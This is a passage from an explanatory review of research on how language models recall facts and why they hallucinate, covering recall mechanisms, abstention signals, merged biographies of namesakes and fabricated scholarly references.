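Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's *state*, and each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into probabilities for the next token.

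### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly. The process has four steps:

1. *Assembling the name.* A name often takes several tokens. Only the last of them can draw on the whole name through attention, so the information collects there.
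2. *Adding attributes.* Feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the network add facts about the subject to this state. When the researchers converted GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" into words, the top ones included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
3. *Passing on the question.* Attention carries the meaning of "is owned by" to the final token.
4. *Selecting the answer.* Attention in later layers picks the requested attribute out of the name's state and moves it to the final token.

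Geva and colleagues tested the order of the steps by blocking attention from the final token to different parts of the sentence. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect was greatest in earlier layers. The selection step worked as described in about 70% of the predictions, so the model must sometimes find the answer in another way.

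The layers involved also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that models based on Qwen rely more on attention in the earliest layers than on feed-forward layers to recall facts. In all these models, the pathway has to form during training. This probably happens during the long plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed before their model learned anything about individuals.

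Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, but their account suggests several places where an error could enter.

| Step | Possible failure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the name | The name resembles a better-known one. | Facts about the wrong person or thing |
| Adding attributes | The parameters hold little about the subject, or the name fails to bring it up. | A guess that fits the type of question |
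| Selecting the answer | The right attribute is present, but another one wins. | A related but wrong answer, such as the Stone Roses for Oasis |
| Deciding whether to answer | The name is familiar, but the requested fact is missing. | A false answer where the model should have abstained |

The last row covers a process, found in chatbots, that is separate from the recall pathway and can stop an answer before it starts.

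### Missing attributes and wrong selections

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for failures at the second and fourth steps. They gave three models about 80,000 incomplete sentences, such as "The capital city of France is", and examined the feed-forward output at the last token of the subject's name. They used a method called the *logit lens* to convert this output into a ranking of every token in the model's vocabulary.

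If the right answer was in the top 1% in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it and then selected something else, and they called the mistake an *extraction* error. Otherwise they called it an *enrichment* error, meaning that the model had not retrieved enough about the subject.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
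| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than the other two models. But Pythia answers slightly fewer questions correctly and has nearly the opposite split, so something else may be involved.

The 1% threshold is also easy to meet. For Llama 2, the answer qualifies if it ranks among the top 320 tokens in any of the 32 layers. If its rank in each layer were random and independent, it would qualify more than a quarter of the time. Layers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. A name that merely suggests "some country" could also raise the right country into the top 320. An extraction error is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge than six correct answers in a row. Yu and colleagues warn that the logit lens is only approximate, particularly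 in early layers.

They have better evidence that the two groups of errors differ. They added random noise to the subject's name until the model preferred the right answer, then swapped individual outputs between the original and altered runs. Feed-forward layers low in the network mattered most for enrichment errors, and attention higher up mattered most for extraction errors. Extraction errors were also easier to disturb. The wrong answer survived 45% of the noise samples for extraction errors, compared with 86% for enrichment errors, as one would expect if the model had come close to giving the right answer in the extraction cases.

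The evidence on confidence is less clear. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but their figures show slightly higher uncertainty for extraction errors (4.76, against 4.54 for enrichment errors).

In extraction errors, the subject's name was usually more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) classifies errors by whether they come from such an association. Errors that come from a strong but misleading association with the subject follow much the same internal process as correct recall, while errors without one do not. Detectors that read the model's internal state therefore had trouble with the first group. For Llama, they scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This limits what to expect from classifiers like those Simhi and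 colleagues trained to separate ignorance from error despite knowledge, because an internal state that shows the model is recalling an answer may not show whether that answer is true.

### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could avoid many of these errors if it noticed that it had little information about a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for signs of this with *sparse autoencoders*. Single numbers in a model's state rarely correspond to single concepts, so researchers look for *directions*, which are particular combinations of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

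state ≈ constant + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction and each *a* is the amount of it in the state. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the number of *a* values above zero, so only a few directions are active on any token. Researchers work out what each direction represents from the text that activates it, since they don't specify the concepts in advance.

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, complete facts about them. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For each direction, they then calculated a score:

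separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

To represent known names, the researchers chose the direction with the highest minimum score across the four categories. They used the reverse difference to find a direction for unknown names. In the smaller model, "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men* activated the known-name direction, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name direction. Of 283 song titles released after the model's training data ended, only 53% activated the unknown-name direction, and 6% activated the known-name direction.

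The researchers next *steered* the chat version of the model by adding one direction to its state, at about twice the size of the state. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question about unknown names. When they removed this direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, and not at all in a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

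Adding the known-name direction could still produce false answers in individual cases. The Gemma model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but with this steering it gave a false answer about him. Steering towards the unknown did not reliably prevent falsehoods either. The unsteered model answered "Berlin" when asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a steering strength of 400, it replied that it could find no information about him, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

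Ferrando and colleagues also linked these directions to the recall pathway. In the smaller Gemma model, the attention that selects an answer was stronger on known names than on unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name direction weakened it even for known names. So the direction seems to affect the selection step as well as the decision to refuse. In the larger model, the main unknown-name direction had little effect on attention, but the second-best one did affect it.

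### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial chatbot that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million *features*, which are similar to the directions in a sparse autoencoder, and traced how the features influence one another. They then tested their results by changing features in Haiku itself.

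One example was Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference with a circuit that refuses by default. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question, and an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin activates them further. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal and allow the model to answer "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named apparently random sports, including chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes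 gave replies such as "Underspecified".

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Haiku declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study.

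The Karpathy answer is a distortion, since both the man and the paper are real. Recognising his name helped remove the refusal that prevented an error in Batson's case, but it did not give Haiku a correct title. Under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, a name can likewise count as known when the model lacks the requested fact, because a model can get two facts about a film right and still be unable to name its writer.

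It is less certain whether the answer was an error from ignorance. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku did not know any of Karpathy's papers, but they do not report asking the question repeatedly or having the model complete a passage about one of them. If Haiku could have named a real paper under another prompt, the answer would count as an error despite knowledge, and a failure of selection could have contributed to it.

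The circuit is also only a partial explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse, and the researchers generally had to push features far beyond their original levels to change an answer. Their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### Does the model normally use these signals?

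Very strong steering can change an answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore repeated Ferrando and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the strong steering effect, but when they kept values along the unknown-name direction within their range on ordinary questions, the model abstained hardly more often than before.

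They also matched questions about known and unknown names and copied the direction's value from an unknown-name question into its known-name partner. They measured how much of the difference in abstention came with it:

strength = increase in abstention after copying ÷ normal difference in abstention between the two questions

For example, if a model abstains on 10% of questions about known names and 60% of those about unknown names, a strength of 1 would raise abstention on known names to 60%, while a strength of 0.1 would raise it only to 15%. In the experiment, the copied values transferred only a small fraction of the difference. A similar test on a direction for refusing instructions showed an effect at natural values, so the method can detect an effect when there is one.

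Familiarity may still play a part in abstention. The information may be spread over many directions, so copying one of them moves little of it. Che and Li tried a broader measure, the average state for known names minus the average for unknown ones, and the results varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the unknown-name value into a known-name question had a strong effect, but replacing it in the unknown-name question had a weak one. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Ferrando and colleagues also found that refusals fell when they removed the direction from Gemma's weights. This is still evidence that the direction matters, although the change affected every layer and token, not just the name.

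Che and Li cite two other audits from 2026 with mixed results. One found that the direction that detects invented names can differ from the direction that produces refusals. The other repeated the work on a Qwen model and found that steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

A model may also refuse because of a date in the question rather than a name. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 296 about facts from before its training data ended. It got 156 of these 296 wrong and refused none of them. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger), it confidently named another actor. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The date seems to have triggered the refusals, not a lack of knowledge about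 the subject.

Kazei could make the same model begin a refusal every time by altering its state just before the answer, but only about a third of these replies were real refusals. In the rest, the model wrote the opening words of a refusal and then answered anyway. Forcing it to write those opening words worked equally well. Pushing the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, which suggests that the direction controls how the reply starts rather than the knowledge behind it. Kazei also looked for a concentrated feature behind the wrong answers and found none. The model seems to attempt an answer by default, unlike Haiku, which refuses by default.

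### Fabrication and distortion in these experiments

Yu and colleagues used sentences about real subjects and checked only the next token, so their results cannot establish that missing attributes lead to fabrication and wrong selections to distortion. Both the enrichment errors (missing attributes) and the extraction errors (wrong selections) in their data are wrong statements about real things, so a lack of stored information can evidently produce distortions too.

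The refusal experiments suggest that the two kinds of error can share a cause. Haiku used much the same circuit to refuse to answer about Josh Batson, who exists, as it did for the invented Michael Batkin. Ferrando and colleagues used real but unknown names to find a direction in Gemma that also responded to altered titles such as "20 Angry Men". These signals apparently track unfamiliarity rather than nonexistence, which fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat invented names much like rare real ones.

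If such a signal fails, the kind of error may depend on what the model writes next. Haiku named a famous paper from Karpathy's field, so the result was a distortion. For an author in a field with few well-known papers, the same failure could lead to an invented title. This explanation is a guess, because Lindsey and colleagues did not trace how Haiku arrived at the ImageNet title.

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, except Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. Kazei switched off Qwen's thinking, although thinking helped models recall facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests. The recall studies follow an answer only up to its first token, but a made-up reference runs to dozens of tokens. A model could therefore recall each part correctly and still combine the parts into a reference that does not exist.

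## Merging people who share a name

A biography can be false even if every statement in it is true of somebody. Suppose two women were called Mary Holt. One was a chemist who was born in Leeds in 1931 and died in 1999. The other was a cyclist from Cork who won a national title in 1958 and died in 1962. A user asks a chatbot about Mary Holt, and it answers, "Mary Holt was a chemist, born in Leeds in 1931. She won a national cycling title in 1958 and died in 1962."

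This answer is a conflation. "Distortion" seems a more useful label here than "chimera", because a reader who looks up the name will find a real chemist and come away with false beliefs about her. "Chimera" would also fit, since nobody lived the life the answer describes.

### Checking each statement separately

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure the accuracy of long texts. It splits a text into short statements and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia:

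FActScore = statements the source supports ÷ all statements

The answer about Mary Holt contains five statements: she was a chemist, she was born in Leeds, she was born in 1931, she won a cycling title in 1958, and she died in 1962. If both women have Wikipedia pages, each statement has a page that supports it, so the score is 100%.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a real case of this. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death to a man in American football. They proposed a corrected measure, D-FActScore, which works in four steps:

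1. A language model splits the text into statements.
2. An annotator or a model groups the statements by the person they appear to describe, using only the text itself.
3. Each group gets the Wikipedia person who fits it best.
4. Only that person's page counts as support for the statements in the group.

The answer about Mary Holt reads as if it describes one woman, so all five statements form a single group. The chemist's page supports three of them, and the cyclist's page supports the other two. The group is therefore matched to the chemist, and the score is 60%. If the chatbot had written "another Mary Holt, a cyclist, won a national title", there would be two groups and the score would be 100%.

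D-FActScore gives every statement equal weight. The biographies in the study had about 21 statements each, so one fact from a namesake lowers the score by about 5 points, whether it is a middle name or a criminal conviction.

### Biographies for 500 ambiguous names

To measure how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. On average, each name belongs to 4.6 Wikipedia entries. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia. The models had to write a biography using only these passages and cite them. The prompt included the title of each passage's page, and some titles identify the person, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)".

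Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models, all from 2023.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People the text seems to describe | People its facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made clear that they were different. Llama's texts nearly always read like a biography of one person, although their facts came from 1.7 people on average. Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama copied more sentences directly from the passages, which made its individual statements accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people.

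The exact gaps are uncertain. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 74% of the statements in Llama's biographies. The gap for Llama was 8.9 points with an automatic version of D-FActScore, about half the gap measured by human annotators. When Chiang and Lee applied the automatic version to all 500 names, the gap was 8.6 points for Llama 2 13B and 8.4 for Llama 2 70B, so the larger model hardly reduced it.

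The models wrote all these biographies from retrieved passages. Chiang and Lee did not ask them to write from memory, so the results cannot show whether retrieval makes mergers more or less common.

A merger like this has at least three possible causes. The name alone may not show which person the user means. The model may have learned about both people but confuse them when it recalls the facts. Or a search tool may return pages about several people, and the model may fail to keep those people separate. The AmbigBio experiment combines an ambiguous name with mixed pages, so other studies are needed to tell the causes apart.

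### When the name does not identify anyone

Identical names alone don't show whether they refer to the same person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on records from the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people with the same name. Given only the names, every model got all five pairs wrong. Given context from the historical sources, such as dates and family relations, one model told four pairs apart and abstained on the fifth. This is a large change, though five pairs is a very small sample.

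Context also helps separate things that share a name on a much larger scale. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a database of 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million things by repeatedly asking a language model for facts. Since "Munich" can mean the city or a 2005 film, each request included a short description of the thing. When a name came up again, the researchers gave the model the statement containing it, along with descriptions of similar entries, and had it classify the thing as new or already listed. They checked 100 pairs of entries with the same name, and the two entries in every pair were different things. Of the cases where the model had merged two uses of the same name, 98% were correct.

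Hu and colleagues also had an automatic judge check 1,000 statements against the web. It rated 92.8% of them true when given the description of the subject and 80.0% when given only the name. The statements were the same both times, so the drop measures how hard it is to check a fact about an ambiguous name, not how often the model makes mistakes.

A description does not always prevent two people who share a name from being merged. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that its method confused two women called Eleonora Gonzaga. One lived from 1493 to 1550 and was the mother of a duke of Urbino. The other married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622.

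### When a common fact suppresses a rarer one

A model may ignore the words in a question that make clear who or what it is about. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, asked a Qwen chatbot to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The strong association between "machine learning" and Bengio seems to have outweighed the word "African". The researchers call this *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a frequent association suppresses a rarer one that shares part of the prompt.

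They measured it by training models from scratch on artificial sentences made of random tokens. The sentences came in two sets that shared most of their words but had different answers, and one set was more common than the other. The measure *R* compares how often the model gives the common answer in the two situations:

*R* = rate of the common answer when the rare one is right ÷ rate of the common answer when it is right

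*R* is 0 if the common answer never replaces the rare one, and 1 if the model ignores the distinguishing words completely. The researchers varied one quantity at a time and fitted three equations:

*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*c)

*R* = *β* log(*L*/*L*c)

*R* = *γ* log(*S*/*S*c)

- *P* is relative popularity, the number of training examples with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. It ranged from 2 to 100.
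- *L* is relative length, the number of tokens in the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the number in the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word "singer" is one token and the rest is six, so *L* is 7.
- *S* is the size of the model.
- *α*, *β*, *γ*, *P*c, *L*c and *S*c are constants fitted to the results.

Each doubling of *P* therefore raises *R* by the same amount, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. *R* is a rate and cannot rise without limit as a logarithm does, so the equations hold only within the range of the experiment. Within that range, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on made-up facts, and the predictions were off by an average of 8% of the true rate.

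The claim about size is surprising, since larger models usually recall more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes a model that must store more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap. The model recalls a fact only if its signal is stronger than the interference from the others, and a larger model has more room to separate them. Both accounts could be right if larger models recall more facts overall but favour the common answer more strongly when two facts compete. Neither account shows how size affects confusion between namesakes.

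Popularity only partly explains these mix-ups. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model mixed up the details of papers with similar titles and authors even when the papers were highly cited. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented place names also suggested that similarity plays a role. People make comparable mistakes, called memory conjunction errors, when they combine parts of separate memories.

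### Restoring the ignored word

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CoDA, changes how the software picks the next token. It hides one word of the prompt at a time and checks whether the model's probabilities change. If hiding "African" makes little difference, the model is probably ignoring it. (*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a similar check.) CoDA then rescores each plausible answer:

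new score = log(probability with the word) − log(probability without it)

Suppose a model gives Bengio a probability of 40% with the word "African" and 45% without it, for a score of about −0.1. An African researcher gets 5% with the word and 0.5% without it, for a score of 2.3. The software would normally pick Bengio, but CoDA picks the African researcher.

CoDA raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about the dates of made-up events from 41.4% to 65.0%. It did this without further training, so the model must have already held some of the answers it had failed to give, and those failures were errors despite knowledge. CoDA worked less well as *P* and *L* grew, and it slightly lowered scores on two of five general tests.

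None of these experiments involved people who share a name. CoDA would also have nothing to restore in the question "Who was Mary Holt?", because no word in it distinguishes the chemist from the cyclist.

### When a search returns several people

Popularity seems to matter less when the model is given documents. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, some passages covered several people but the biography described only one. The model chose the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in 45% to 55% of these cases, about the rate expected from a random choice between two people. Overshadowing by a famous namesake therefore does not seem to be the main problem with retrieved pages.

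Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested the same five-document arrangement with questions instead of biographies. They used 36,098 questions about ambiguous names, such as when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B gave both periods as the career of one senator. GPT-4 named both men and gave the right dates for each.

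The researchers scored how often an answer included both a correct fact and the name of the person it belonged to. Scores were between 0.70 and 0.80 when the models were given a single relevant document, but between 0.23 and 0.47 when they were given documents about several namesakes. Leaving out one of the namesakes also lowers the score, so the drop is not due to mergers alone.

GPT-4's share of complete answers rose from 38% to 58% when it was shown two worked examples that listed each person separately. Chiang and Lee had found no consistent benefit from worked examples with ambiguous names, but each of their examples described only one person. Worked examples may need to show the model how to keep people apart. However, Lee and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B did worse with the examples that listed people separately.

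Evidence on current assistants is thinner. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of assistants that answer from retrieved sources, GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification on 66 of 105 questions about Ireland instead of answering them. The other three models answered, and some of their answers were about Ohio, presumably because Ohio also has a Dublin. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) found that research agents often make the opposite mistake of listing one thing several times under different names. Neither study measures how often assistants merge people, but one such merger led to the lawsuit *Battle v. Microsoft*.

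### What a more specific question can fix

If the only problem is an ambiguous name, adding "the cyclist" should solve it. A user who does not know about the namesake has no reason to add this, so the assistant would have to ask which person is meant or describe both.

By Zhang and colleagues' equation for length, a longer description should work better than a short one. Adding one distinguishing token to a nine-token question gives an *L* of 10, while adding six gives 2.5. But the extra words may help less if the model confuses the two women internally. The Qwen chatbot ignored the word "African" in the question, and no description can supply facts the model never learned.

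Word order might matter too. According to Geva and colleagues, models gather facts about a subject at the last token of its name. Given "Mary Holt, the cyclist", a model would therefore start gathering facts before it reached "cyclist", the word that identifies her. "The cyclist Mary Holt" might work better, but this is a guess that needs testing.

When a model uses a search tool, a specific question helps if the search returns only pages about the right person. If the results still include pages about other people with the same name, the model has to separate them. The models in the AmbigBio experiment often failed to do this, even when the page titles identified which person each page was about. However, the request didn't specify which person to write about, and a more specific request might have prevented some mergers.

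Asking the question in three ways would help identify the cause. Suppose the chatbot merges the two women when asked about "Mary Holt" without search. If it gets the facts right for "the cyclist Mary Holt", the bare name was probably the problem. If it still calls her a chemist, it may be mixing up the two women in its memory, or it may have no information about the cyclist. If it answers the question about the cyclist correctly without search but merges the women when search is on, the retrieved pages are the likely cause.

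## False references assembled from real parts

A scholarly reference is easier to take apart than a merged biography, where a reader has to work out whose life each statement came from. A reference has separate fields: authors, title, journal or conference, year, volume, pages and often an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). Anyone can look up each field and check whether the work exists. Citations of court rulings have a similar structure, and some of them have also proved false.

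Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, listed 100 false references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. This is one of them, field by field.

| Field | Entry in the reference | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Claudia Goldin | A real and famous economist |
| Title | "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" | None of Goldin's works |
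| Journal | *American Economic Review* | A real journal |
| Volume, issue and pages | 104(5), 348–353 | An unrelated article in that journal |
| Year | 2014 | The year of that issue |

Every field except the title is real, but no such article exists, so the reference is a chimera. Goldin published a well-known article on the gender pay gap, "A Grand Gender Convergence", in the same journal one issue earlier, in 2014. The false reference may be a garbled version of it, but a reader who searches for the false title will find nothing.

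Another reference on the list credits "Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference: A whitepaper" to Itay Hubara and four colleagues. The title belongs to a 2018 paper by Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi. The five people listed, one with the wrong first name, wrote a different paper, and the identifier belongs to a third. A search for the title does lead to a real work, so the reference is a distortion, like the answer that attributed Turing's paper to Shannon. More specifically, it is a conflation, because it merges details of three papers.

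### Invented and inaccurate references in chatbot essays

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, counted nonexistent works separately from errors in references to real ones. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge, and searched for all 636 works cited. They classed a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both title and authors. If the work was real, they counted a wrong journal, year or page number as an error.

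Among references to real works, the reported error rate was 43% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for GPT-4. The table converts these rates into shares of all references.

| | GPT-3.5 (222 references) | GPT-4 (414 references) |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | 55% | 18% |
| The work is real, but the reference has a substantive error | 20% | 20% |
| The work is real and the reference has no substantive error | 26% | 62% |

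GPT-4 invented far fewer works, but inaccurate references to real works made up the same share of its output.

The inaccurate references mostly had wrong numbers. GPT-3.5 gave a wrong volume, issue or page number for 34% of the real articles and chapters, and GPT-4 did so for 13%. They gave a wrong title for only 6% and 3% of real works, respectively. Part of this contrast arises because Walters and Wilder would have found no match for a reference with a badly wrong title or author list, and would have counted the whole work as fabricated.

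The fabricated articles nearly always had a real journal attached, and both models invented the journal for only 2% of them. But 70% of the book chapters cited by each model did not exist, and in many cases the book didn't exist either. The two models cited only 33 chapters in total.

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test of GPT-4o in which 35 of 176 references were to nonexistent works. Of the 141 real ones, 36% had a wrong DOI and 15% a wrong author list. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedics, or 7%, were fabricated. Fewer than half of all the references were correct in all seven fields checked, so at least 43% must have pointed to a real work but had something wrong or missing, far more than the 7% that were invented. These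 tests used different subjects and standards, so they can't establish a trend.

### How many reach published papers

Authors may check or discard what a chatbot gives them, so these rates do not show how many false references end up in print. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated this from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The estimate took four steps:

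1. They searched for each reference's title in an index built from two scholarly databases, and found 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and to repair titles that their software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
4. They compared the unmatched rate with the rate before chatbots became common, and attributed the excess to hallucination.

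The last step matters because some real works are missing from every database, and people made mistakes in references long before 2022. In simplified form:

nonexistent references ≈ (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before chatbots) × number of references

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That came to about 12,700 nonexistent references in one month. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming the trend held until December.

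The figure is approximate because it includes a projection for the last four months, and because nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a 10% sample and apparently scaled up the result. It also covers only references with nonexistent titles, so it would include the Goldin reference but not the Hubara reference, whose title is real. The estimate is therefore close to a count of fabrications and leaves out most distortions.

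Other evidence supports the link with language models. Nonexistent references were more common in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. Most affected papers contained only a few nonexistent references among many real ones.

It is harder to establish how common fabricated references are than to show that they are increasing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' study with one in *The Lancet*, in which Topaz and colleagues checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The two teams used different papers and methods, but both found a steep increase. In Topaz and colleagues' data, the share of papers with a fabricated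 reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

### Who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also looked up the authors named in the arXiv references. Names in the hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match any researcher's profile, so language models probably invented some of the authors along with the titles.

When the names did match, they tended to belong to prominent researchers, who had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common. Famous names occur more often in training text, so the result fits the experiments on overshadowing. But the real references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers, so the preference may affect everything a model recommends.

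In many sciences the senior researcher is listed last, but this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the hallucinated references. If models had copied whole author lists from real papers, they should have kept the usual order, so the difference suggests that they often put the lists together name by name.

### One hundred references from NeurIPS

Zhao and colleagues' method estimates the total number of false references without identifying them, so it can't show how the fields of a false reference fit together. Those details are visible in GPTZero's NeurIPS list. The company ran its citation checker on 4,841 accepted papers, and its staff reviewed the references that the software flagged. They published 100, from 53 papers. GPTZero sells the checker, as The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out, so it has an interest in finding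 errors. But it printed each reference with a comment on what matched and what did not, so others can check its judgement.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references into five categories.

| Category | Ansari's definition | References |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real scholarly work | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | A mixture of real and invented elements | 27 |
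| Identifier hijacking | A valid identifier that belongs to another paper | 4 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" as the author | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | An invented title that suits the field | 1 |

Ansari classified all the references himself, using GPTZero's comments, so there is no measure of how closely a second person would have agreed. He also reports that every reference combined at least two kinds of failure, but this follows from his procedure, because he assigned each one a primary and a secondary category.

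The label "total fabrication" is too strong for most of the 66. Ansari defines it as a reference whose authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented. But one of his examples, an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", names a real journal, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. In its comments, GPTZero describes the journal itself as nonexistent for only two of the 100 references, so nearly all the 66 must name a real journal, conference or preprint server. One real field doesn't make a reference a chimera, and the avatar article is close to pure invention. Still, the figure of 66 does not show that models usually make up references from nothing.

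"Partial attribute corruption" has the opposite problem, since it puts chimeras and distortions together. One example is a chimera that takes nine authors from a real 2020 paper and credits them with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", an article they did not write. Another is a reference to MuSR, a real paper about testing how well language models reason. It gets the title right but leaves out two of the authors, adds one who had no part in the paper, and gives the wrong conference and year. This is a distortion, because a reader could still find the paper.

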